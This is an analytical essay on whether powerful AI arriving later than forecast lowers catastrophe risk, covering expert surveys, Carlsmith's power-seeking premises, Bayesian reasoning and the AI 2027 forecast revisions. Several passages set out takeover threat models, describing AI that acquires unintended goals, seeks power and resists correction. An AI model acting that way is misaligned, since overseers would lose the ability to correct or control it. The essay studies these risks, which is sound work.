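# Whether later-than-forecast AI arrival lowers catastrophe risk

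## The argument from late arrival to low risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts that people have expected machines to match human general intelligence since the first computers of the 1940s, and that the expected date has kept receding for most of the time since. The expectation has come with a warning that such machines could escape human control, with irreversible consequences. Many people reason that because powerful AI, like other promised technologies, keeps arriving later than forecast, an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

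"Powerful AI" is used loosely for several things. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels, ideally given as a probability distribution rather than a single year. *Catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent, worldwide loss of human control over the future. Some writers define it more broadly. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, also counted a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever and a global tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

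### The inference in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs:

1. Transformative technologies arrive later than people promise.
2. Powerful AI is a technology of this kind, so it too will arrive later than promised.
3. Therefore an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

Step 1 has a good deal of historical support. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts the hydrogen bomb, which physicists built in the 1950s, with controlled fusion, which power stations still do not run on. Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. In those cases, though, most of the wait came after the invention.

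Step 2 is less secure than it used to be. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. So AI has recently arrived later than its sellers promised but earlier than most others forecast. Individual forecasts also change, and those behind the scenario *AI 2027* first moved later and then, in November 2026, sharply earlier.

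Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, step 3 does not follow, because they are about when AI arrives and step 3 is about the outcome. The missing premise is that a later arrival lowers the chance of disaster once AI arrives by enough to make disaster unlikely.

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Write $p(t)$ for the probability that powerful AI arrives in year $t$, and $r(t)$ for the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that it arrives in that year. The overall risk is

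$$R = \sum_t p(t)\, r(t).$$

A delay shifts the weight of $p$ towards later years. If $r$ is 10% in every year, AI is sure to arrive eventually, and the sum runs over all future years, then $R$ is 10% both before and after the shift. The delay lowers $R$ only if $r$ is smaller in the later years. That depends on what people do in the meantime, above all on progress in *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

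### Transition risk and state risk

Some dangers, which Bostrom calls *state risks*, accumulate for as long as the world stays in an exposed condition. A soldier faces a state risk while his head is above the parapet, and the world faces one while it has nuclear weapons. Bostrom contrasts these with *step risks*, which are one-off dangers attached to an event and disappear once the event is over. His example is a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) calls a step risk a *transition risk*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

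Bostrom argues that the creation of superintelligence could be a transition risk of this kind if the takeoff is fast. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff may be fast or slow whatever year it starts, so *AI Timelines*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and rationality, is right to separate takeoff speed from timelines. Bostrom suggests that the amount of danger in a fast takeoff depends on the preparations people have made beforehand and hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasts milliseconds or hours.

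There is always some reason to end exposure to a state risk sooner. For transition risks, EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* says there is no presumption for or against postponement, because the effect of delay depends on the particular risk. Waiting a year to cross a minefield, for example, doesn't make the crossing safer if nobody clears any mines in the meantime.

Bostrom writes that arguments for getting superintelligence early assume it is equally risky whenever it comes. He sees "quite strong reasons" to think that the risk will decline over several decades. Researchers would have longer to work out how to control such a system, and slow improvements in international cooperation or public reasoning might have time to take effect. His book, the one critics of AI alarm most often attack, therefore contains a version of the missing premise. However, the decline he describes takes decades,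 and the largest part of it depends on people doing the research.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* observes that a delay can reduce the transition risk from superintelligence while state risks from other sources accumulate, including some that a well-aligned superintelligence could have removed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have risky surgery. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die of the disease first.

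AI may not be wholly a transition risk. Bostrom concedes that it may be deployed gradually rather than launched at a single moment. He also summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as society runs it, which makes it a state risk. In that model, a later start reduces the number of dangerous years before any given date but does not change the risk in each year.

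### A survey about dates, read as a survey about danger

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, put the inference into print with data attached. That March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the breakdown:

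| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni added the last two rows together and wrote that, for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. The third row covers a wide range of opinion. One fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." That fellow would have chosen the same option on the form as someone who expected superintelligence in 26 years.

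Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous, and had treated distant dates as judgments that it was safe. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was still worried. They added that the headline could just as fairly have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

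Another survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked about danger. Bostrom ran it with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and it included the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported the average probabilities in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* as 40% for "on balance good" and 8% for existential catastrophe. These respondents did not agree that AI would be disastrous, but they saw a risk that few people would accept from any other technology. They did so even though more than half of them, in line with Etzioni's results, thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level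 AI to become as likely as not.

In their reply, Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom had not predicted imminent superintelligence. In the preface to his book, he states that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict its date precisely. He thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late arrival. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also cited Ernest Rutherford as a scientist who confidently underestimated what was possible. On 11 September 1933 he dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

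Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his survey included no question about danger.

Etzioni's considered position was more moderate than the headline. In an interview with Joe Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a horizon of 50 or 100 years or more, but disputed that it was urgent. This argument is better than the three-step one because it concludes only that the problem can wait, but it also assumes that a warning will come early enough to act on. Etzioni later proposed warnings, which he called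 canaries after the birds in coal mines. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems, and records his view that by the time a machine passes the full Turing test it will be too late.

Whether such canaries would suffice depends on how long the safety work takes. Muehlhauser had already written that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but still wanted work to start at once because they thought a good outcome would require several decades of research and coordination. If the work does take several decades, an arrival 30 years away leaves little or no time to spare.

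### David Sacks in August 2025

Nine years later, David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew the general conclusion that the warnings had failed. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. In Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post approvingly. He liked GPT-5 but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

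Very little of Sacks's post concerns timing, so it is not mainly an argument from lateness. He gives no date for AGI, and comes closest in an aside that predictions of job loss are "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Most of Sacks's case is about takeoff. He writes that pessimists had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become godlike. Instead, he says, the leading models had clustered around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. This is reasonable evidence that a fast takeoff was not already under way in 2025, but weaker evidence against a later one. Sacks stresses that the models of the day could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their output. Systems at that level could perform similarly for years, and one could still get far ahead later, once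 it was able to do the research that improves it.

Sacks also expected competition to keep any single company or system from holding all the power. Five large American companies were fighting for the lead, and he expected open-source models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. The outcome he fears most is a union of corporate and state power that censors the public. Competition may make that less likely while raising the risk of extinction or of AI that nobody controls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the winner of a race may be whichever developer skipped alignment, since an unaligned superintelligence takes less work to build.

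Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. In September 2026 he still thought the fears were overblown, and in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he said they were "becoming a panic". Sound or not, his arguments about takeoff and competition do not depend on whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2058.

### The claim that the date is irrelevant

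Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence think the danger is the same whether it arrives in five years or twenty, during the present boom or after another "AI winter" of stalled progress. The only question about timing that matters to them is whether it arrives within the lifetime of people now living. This view can also be easier to argue, since a listener who scoffs at a five-year forecast may readily accept that AGI will come in their lifetime.

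This amounts to claiming that $r(t)$ in the formula is flat, which needs an argument as much as the opposite claim does. The date determines which kinds of work can finish in time. For example, a plan to raise human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter researchers who result might work if AI is 40 years away, but would be useless if it is three years away. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, urges readers to choose actions that make sense on any timeline and to spend less time discussing dates. One commenter agrees that people focus too much on a median year, but argues that a narrower range of dates would still improve many decisions.

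Toby Ord's view fits neither camp well. In *Broad Timelines*, he holds that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that sensible plans have to cover a wide range of dates. His own guess is later than that of many in the field. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he puts transformative AI about a decade away. He also says there that it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

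### Four possible verdicts on a delay

Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI is expected in 2030 but will arrive in 2040, and that arrival in 2030 would have carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. Four conclusions about the ten-year delay are possible.

| Verdict | Conditional risk in 2040 | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Risk postponed | Still 10% | Nothing that happens in the ten years affects how safely AI arrives |
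| Risk reduced | Lower, say 4% | Researchers or governments use the time to make AI safer |
| Risk increased | Higher, say 15% | Conditions worsen during the wait, so that AI arrives more suddenly or in less careful hands |
| Risk never real | Close to zero, as it would have been in 2030 | The warning was mistaken, and the delay helped to reveal the mistake |

The first three verdicts depend on whether the delay changes the danger itself, while the fourth concerns only what people know about the danger. A missed date can change what they know only if it is evidence against the reasons for the warning as well as against the forecast.

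Whether a delay lowers risk depends largely on what caused it. Developers might have practised *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and spent the time on safety. Or researchers might have lacked one idea while companies went on buying chips, creating an *overhang*, a stock of unused inputs that lets AI jump ahead once the missing piece arrives. State risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, also accumulate during the delay. If the chance of such a catastrophe over those ten years outweighs the gain in AI safety, humanity's total risk is higher even though AI itself is safer.

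## How a later date lowers a risk estimate that has a deadline

Many published estimates of AI risk have a deadline. Toby Ord's best-known figure is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI "this century", and other forecasts end in 2050 or 2070. When people come to expect AI later, part of the risk moves past the deadline and the estimate falls, even if nothing has made AI safer.

### Risk by a date

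The sum in the previous section ran over all future years. For an estimate with a deadline, the sum stops at that year, $H$. Write $F(H)$ for the probability that powerful AI has arrived by then. Suppose that the conditional risk is the same number, $r$, whenever AI arrives, and that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival. Then the risk by year $H$ is

$$R(H) = r \times F(H).$$

If AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives, the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 16%. If slower progress than expected then leads forecasters to cut the chance of arrival by 2050 to 40%, the risk by 2050 halves to 8%. But if AI is sure to arrive eventually, the eventual risk is still 20%, because the other eight percentage points have moved to after 2050.

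Suppose also that researchers use the longer wait to bring the conditional risk down to 15%:

| Case | Conditional risk | Arrival by 2050 | Risk by 2050 | Risk after 2050 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| Later, equally dangerous | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Later and safer | 15% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 15% |

The risk by 2050 has now fallen by ten points. If the date changes first, the later date accounts for eight of those points, which are postponement, and the safety work accounts for two, which are reduction. If the conditional risk changes first, while the chance of arrival is still 80%, the safety work accounts for four points and the date for six. The eventual risk falls by five points, all of them reduction, whichever change comes first. Someone who looks only at 2050 sees a large improvement that is mostly postponement,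 and misses much of the reduction in eventual risk, which comes later.

How much a later date lowers the estimate also depends on the deadline. If the expected arrival moves from 2035 to 2060, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2050 drops sharply, while the estimated risk by 2100 barely changes.

### Reading a published estimate

Dividing the estimate by the forecaster's own probability that AI arrives before the deadline gives the risk if AI does arrive by then. Ord broke down his 10% estimate this way in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put about 50% on humanity creating something more intelligent than itself this century, and 20% on losing control of the future if it does. A reader who agrees with Ord's 20% but thinks the chance of arrival this century is 25% would get 5%. *How Do AI Timelines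 Affect Existential Risk?* points out that Ord's estimate allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk, so the 20% does not measure the danger of AI that nobody tries to make safe.

A more detailed example comes from the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who estimated the risk by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could do with more power. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

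| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
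| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to about 5%. Only the first premise, at 65%, is a forecast of when the technology becomes available, and the other five multiply to about 8%. Someone who halves the 65% because progress looks slow gets a total of 2.6% without disputing any of the reasons for worry. Carlsmith says his numbers are specific to 2070 and would be higher with a later deadline or if the systems were assumed to exist. His main argument does not need a date, and he chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

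The 8% still depends partly on when the systems arrive. When Carlsmith set the third premise at 40%, he took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress. He would presumably have chosen a higher number for systems arriving in 2025. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10% without giving a new breakdown, so the change could reflect earlier arrival, greater danger or both.

The 11 participants in a forecast by Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by then. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a takeover risk of about 31% if transformative AI arrives by 2100. This is rough, because the two questions define AI slightly differently and individual answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Five of the forecasters had not been highly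 engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, before they joined Samotsvety. They gave a slightly higher chance of transformative AI, 86%, but a lower chance of takeover, 14%, which implies a conditional risk of about 16%.

The division can mislead when harm does not follow arrival quickly. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, against 20% for the concerned group. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so differences over when AI arrives seem to explain almost none of the disagreement.

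Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected capable AI this century but thought it would take very much longer to gain that much power. If catastrophe comes $L$ years after arrival, the formula becomes $R(H) = r \times F(H-L)$. With a gap of centuries, the risk by 2100 is close to zero however large $r$ is. The median risk estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Some of that convergence arose because this question also counted outcomes such as AI halving the population or making people very unhappy. Even so, the sceptics spread their risk fairly evenly over the thousand years while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100, so a good part of their disagreement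 about risk by 2100 was about when catastrophe would happen.

Different deadlines can also make two groups seem to disagree more than they do. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was surprised that its 44 respondents gave higher risk estimates than people at the same organisations had given earlier. One of the commenter's possible explanations was that many of the earlier estimates covered only the next 100 years.

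A later date does not automatically change a risk estimate that has no deadline. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between those surveys, the year by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

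The formula also fits poorly where the harm does not require very advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Systems far short of superintelligence could cause an event of that size, so news that superintelligence will be late should barely change those figures.

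### What postponement is worth

Postponed risk is still risk, but moving it later can be worth a great deal to people alive now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone when it arrives, and consider a woman who would otherwise live until 2070. If AI arrives in 2030, she stands to lose 40 years, an expected loss of eight. If it arrives in 2050, the expected loss is four. Her father, who would otherwise die in 2045, has an expected loss of three years in the first case and none in the second, because he never faces the event. (This leaves out what a safe AI might have done for them, such as curing their diseases, which Bostrom's 2026 model of timing includes.)

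The benefit of a later date depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life. Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A 20% chance would amount to 1.6 billion, whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, if the population stays the same size. But the later date would give the people who would have died in 2030 more years of life, and it would let others live for a while who would otherwise never have been born.

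Someone who cares equally about all future generations will see much less value in postponement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explains that, under strong longtermism, an action's effect on the far future matters most. Suppose humanity would last another million years if it avoided an AI catastrophe. Moving a 20% risk of extinction back by 20 years would then add four expected years of human history, while cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would add about 10,000. The woman in the example gains more from the 20-year postponement, which is worth four years to her, than from the one-point cut with arrival still in 2030, which is worth less than five months.

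Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a delay is good news. The extra years matter to the longtermist mainly if what happens during them lowers the conditional risk, but the woman has reason to welcome them even if nobody uses them well.

A delay would also matter to both of them if it made AI less likely ever to arrive. So far the example has assumed that arrival is certain. If there is instead a 10% chance that nobody ever builds powerful AI, the eventual risk falls from 20% to 18%, although the risk conditional on arrival is still 20%.

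### Why "late" is weak evidence for "never"

The more surprising a delay in AI's arrival is, the more it should raise the probability that AI never arrives. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century away. Suppose someone with the same median also puts 5% on AI never arriving. If 2038 ends without it, that eliminates half of the original probability but leaves the 5% intact, so the chance of "never" doubles to 10% and the chance that AI arrives later is 90%.

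A forecaster who had been 90% sure that AI would arrive by 2038, with 5% on "never", would have to raise "never" to 50% if 2038 passed without it. A delay is strong evidence for "never" only if the forecaster had given late arrival very little probability, in this case 5%. The forecaster should probably question that original confidence first.

Besides Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, Wiblin and colleagues take two more cases from Ord's book in which a technology looked remote just before it arrived. Two years before he achieved heavier-than-air flight, Wilbur Wright predicted that it was at least 50 years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the first reactor. These cases were chosen because the technology did arrive, so they do not show how often apparently remote inventions arrive, but in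 both cases the inventors themselves misjudged the date.

Ord says that if scaling up current methods has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary. That would be a reason to expect such AI later, and perhaps to be even less sure of the date, since nobody knows when those breakthroughs will come.

Evidence that powerful AI will never arrive would have to concern whether people can build it at all, or whether they will choose to. Carlsmith expects humanity to become able to build artificial agents that rival or exceed people "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". He argues that human intelligence is nowhere near a hard limit, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull.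 A discovery that some essential part of intelligence cannot run on any feasible machine would be strong evidence against his expectation, much stronger than several missed forecasts.

Lack of demand would be another kind of evidence. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that incentives to build the systems he worried about would be weak, perhaps because collections of specialised tools could do the same work. Weak incentives were more plausible in 2021 than they are now that companies sell AI agents.

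Ord thinks that if superintelligence is never built, the most plausible reason is that people chose not to build it. He points out that around 1900 many intellectuals assumed people would redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. Scientists gained much of that ability, yet hardly anyone clones humans or tries to engineer superior ones. Ord attributes this mainly to moral change rather than to laboratory inspections. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence, and prefers that word to "pause" because a pause ends automatically, whereas ending a moratorium takes a decision. He thinks a long moratorium might become normal and easier to keep, though it could also provoke a backlash. If AI researchers came to regard superintelligence as shameful, or governments agreed on a ban they could verify, that would be much better evidence that it will never be built than another decade of disappointing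 products.

Even a successful ban could later collapse. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the ban would have about even odds of lasting 70 years. Most adults alive when it began would probably die before anyone built superintelligence, but later generations would probably live to see it. Unless somebody had made it safer in the meantime, the risk of catastrophe once it was built would be the same as if there had been no ban.

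## What a missed forecast says about whether the danger is real

If a geologist warns that a volcano will erupt by June and it is still quiet in July, the villagers below have some reason to doubt the geologist's forecasts, but no new reason to think that lava would miss the village if the volcano did erupt. Similarly, if AI arrives later than forecast, the missed date is evidence against the forecast, but it may or may not be evidence against the danger being real.

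### How to weigh a missed date

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the question precise. Write $W$ for the theory behind the warning, $A$ for a rival theory, and $L$ for the observation that AI is late. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid L)}{P(A \mid L)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(L \mid W)}{P(L \mid A)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds on $W$ against $A$ before anyone knew that AI would be late. The second is the probability of lateness under $W$ divided by its probability under $A$. Lateness counts against $W$ only if this fraction is below 1, meaning that on-time arrival was more likely under $W$ than under $A$.

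Suppose a reader starts with even odds on $W$ and $A$, and that AI had a 30% chance of being late under $W$ and an 80% chance under $A$. Once AI is late, the odds of $W$ to $A$ become 3 to 8, so the probability of $W$ falls from 50% to about 27%. That is a large drop, but the warning still has a substantial chance of being right.

The effect of the other 73% on the reader's estimate of the danger depends on the rival theory $A$. If $A$ is the theory that AI will always be easy to control, the reader has good reason to worry less, but if $A$ is the theory that AI is just as dangerous and needs another 20 years, the reader now expects the same danger later.

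A missed forecast damages a confident forecaster's credibility more than a cautious one's. In April 2024 the entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had essentially just moved the date back by two years. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply. Musk's first miss is a good reason to discount his new date, but it gives little reason to discount people who never expected such AI by 2025.

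### Warnings that fixed no date

The main argument that AI is dangerous concerns goals and control, and none of its steps depends on whether a highly capable system arrives in 2030 or 2060. Developers may fail to give an AI system the goals they intend. A system with other goals could have reasons to gain power and resist correction, since both would help it achieve almost anything. If it were far more capable than people, it might succeed. Most of Carlsmith's premises are also about these steps.

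For someone who accepts the argument but has no view about dates, lateness is equally probable whether the argument is right or wrong. If that probability is 80% either way, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so lateness does not change the odds that the argument is right.

Missed forecasts don't weaken the argument that the danger is real, but other evidence could. The argument would be weaker if researchers could reliably find out what goals a system had acquired in training, or if increasingly capable systems kept accepting correction even when they could avoid it. This answers the sceptic's possible complaint that an argument which survives every missed date can never be refuted. Early arrival wouldn't strengthen the argument either, because if slow progress is irrelevant to whether AI can be controlled, so is fast progress.

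### When one model produces both the date and the danger

The people who forecast when AI will arrive are often the same people who warn about it, and they derive both the dates and the warnings from the same picture of how AI works. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that take over coding and then AI research at a leading company. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and superintelligence follows within the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, it kills everyone. The feedback loop is why superintelligence comes so soon and why people have so little time to notice that its goals are wrong. If the loop is much weaker than the scenario assumes, the early date is wrong and the danger is also smaller.

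This is the best argument for inferring safety from lateness, and it is partly right. Suppose the reader in the example puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if the feedback model is correct and 10% if it is not. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall risk is 25%. When lateness cuts the model's probability to 27%, the risk falls to about 18%. More missed forecasts cannot push it below 10%, because that is the risk the reader sees without the feedback model. To go lower, the reader would need some reason to think that AI is easier to control, or less able to do harm, than they had supposed.

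Slow progress is also direct evidence against a sudden takeoff. If AI is going to transform AI research, it should noticeably speed up that research before taking it over completely. Early in 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that AI tools made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Still, someone who doubted the feedback loop could fairly cite the figures, along with Sacks's observation that the leading models had stayed close together.

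### Why a late start can still lead to a fast takeoff

The date when takeoff starts and the speed of takeoff are separate quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives estimates of both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 scenario, had a median of 2029 for the full automation of coding, followed by a takeoff of about one year. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. Both takeoffs are fast by ordinary standards, and Lifland's later start date does not itself make his takeoff longer.

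The same update can make the forecast arrival date somewhat more worrying and the expected speed of takeoff somewhat less so. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in August 2026. They also changed their model to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI system on improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

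Slow early progress is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it looks, because accelerating processes start slowly. In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. On that assumption, coders become about 20 times as fast by May 2028, which is roughly the level at which he thinks companies could do without human programmers. The same assumption implies that coders were only 1.25 times as fast in October 2025. Someone measuring the effect then would have found a modest gain, even though progress was already on the path to full automation.

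The cause of the delay matters too. If AI is late because companies built fewer data centres than expected, the delay is hardly evidence about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It would be much better evidence against the loop if AI had become very good at research tasks and research had still not sped up. A late start could even make the takeoff faster, for example if unused chips had accumulated in the meantime.

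### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

In the spring of 2025, the scenario's creators thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later, as they explained in a note added that November. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the project's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

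If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that is only limited evidence against forecasters whose median is later than 2027, because they gave that outcome at least a 50% chance. Suppose we start by giving equal probability to such a forecaster's view and to a rival theory under which AGI was certain not to arrive by then. The probability of the forecaster's view would then fall from 50% to no lower than one in three. In June 2025 Lifland gave AGI only a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027, so the probability of his view would fall from 50% to about 45%.

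The forecasts then moved later, and then earlier again. In the table, an "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher", which is a harder milestone, is AI so useful that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

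| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | AGI | 2029 | about 2032 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Newspapers noticed the move to later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo commented that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The forecasters had delayed their date for the automation of coding, which the headline described as a delay of the catastrophe. The new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as the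 article acknowledged.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Some of the apparent slowness came from a mistake in a graph. On METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, progress ran at 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, but at 104% of the pace of a central curve from the model they had meant to show.

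At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So even February's disappointing result implied that the takeoff would start a year or two late and last two years instead of one. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%.

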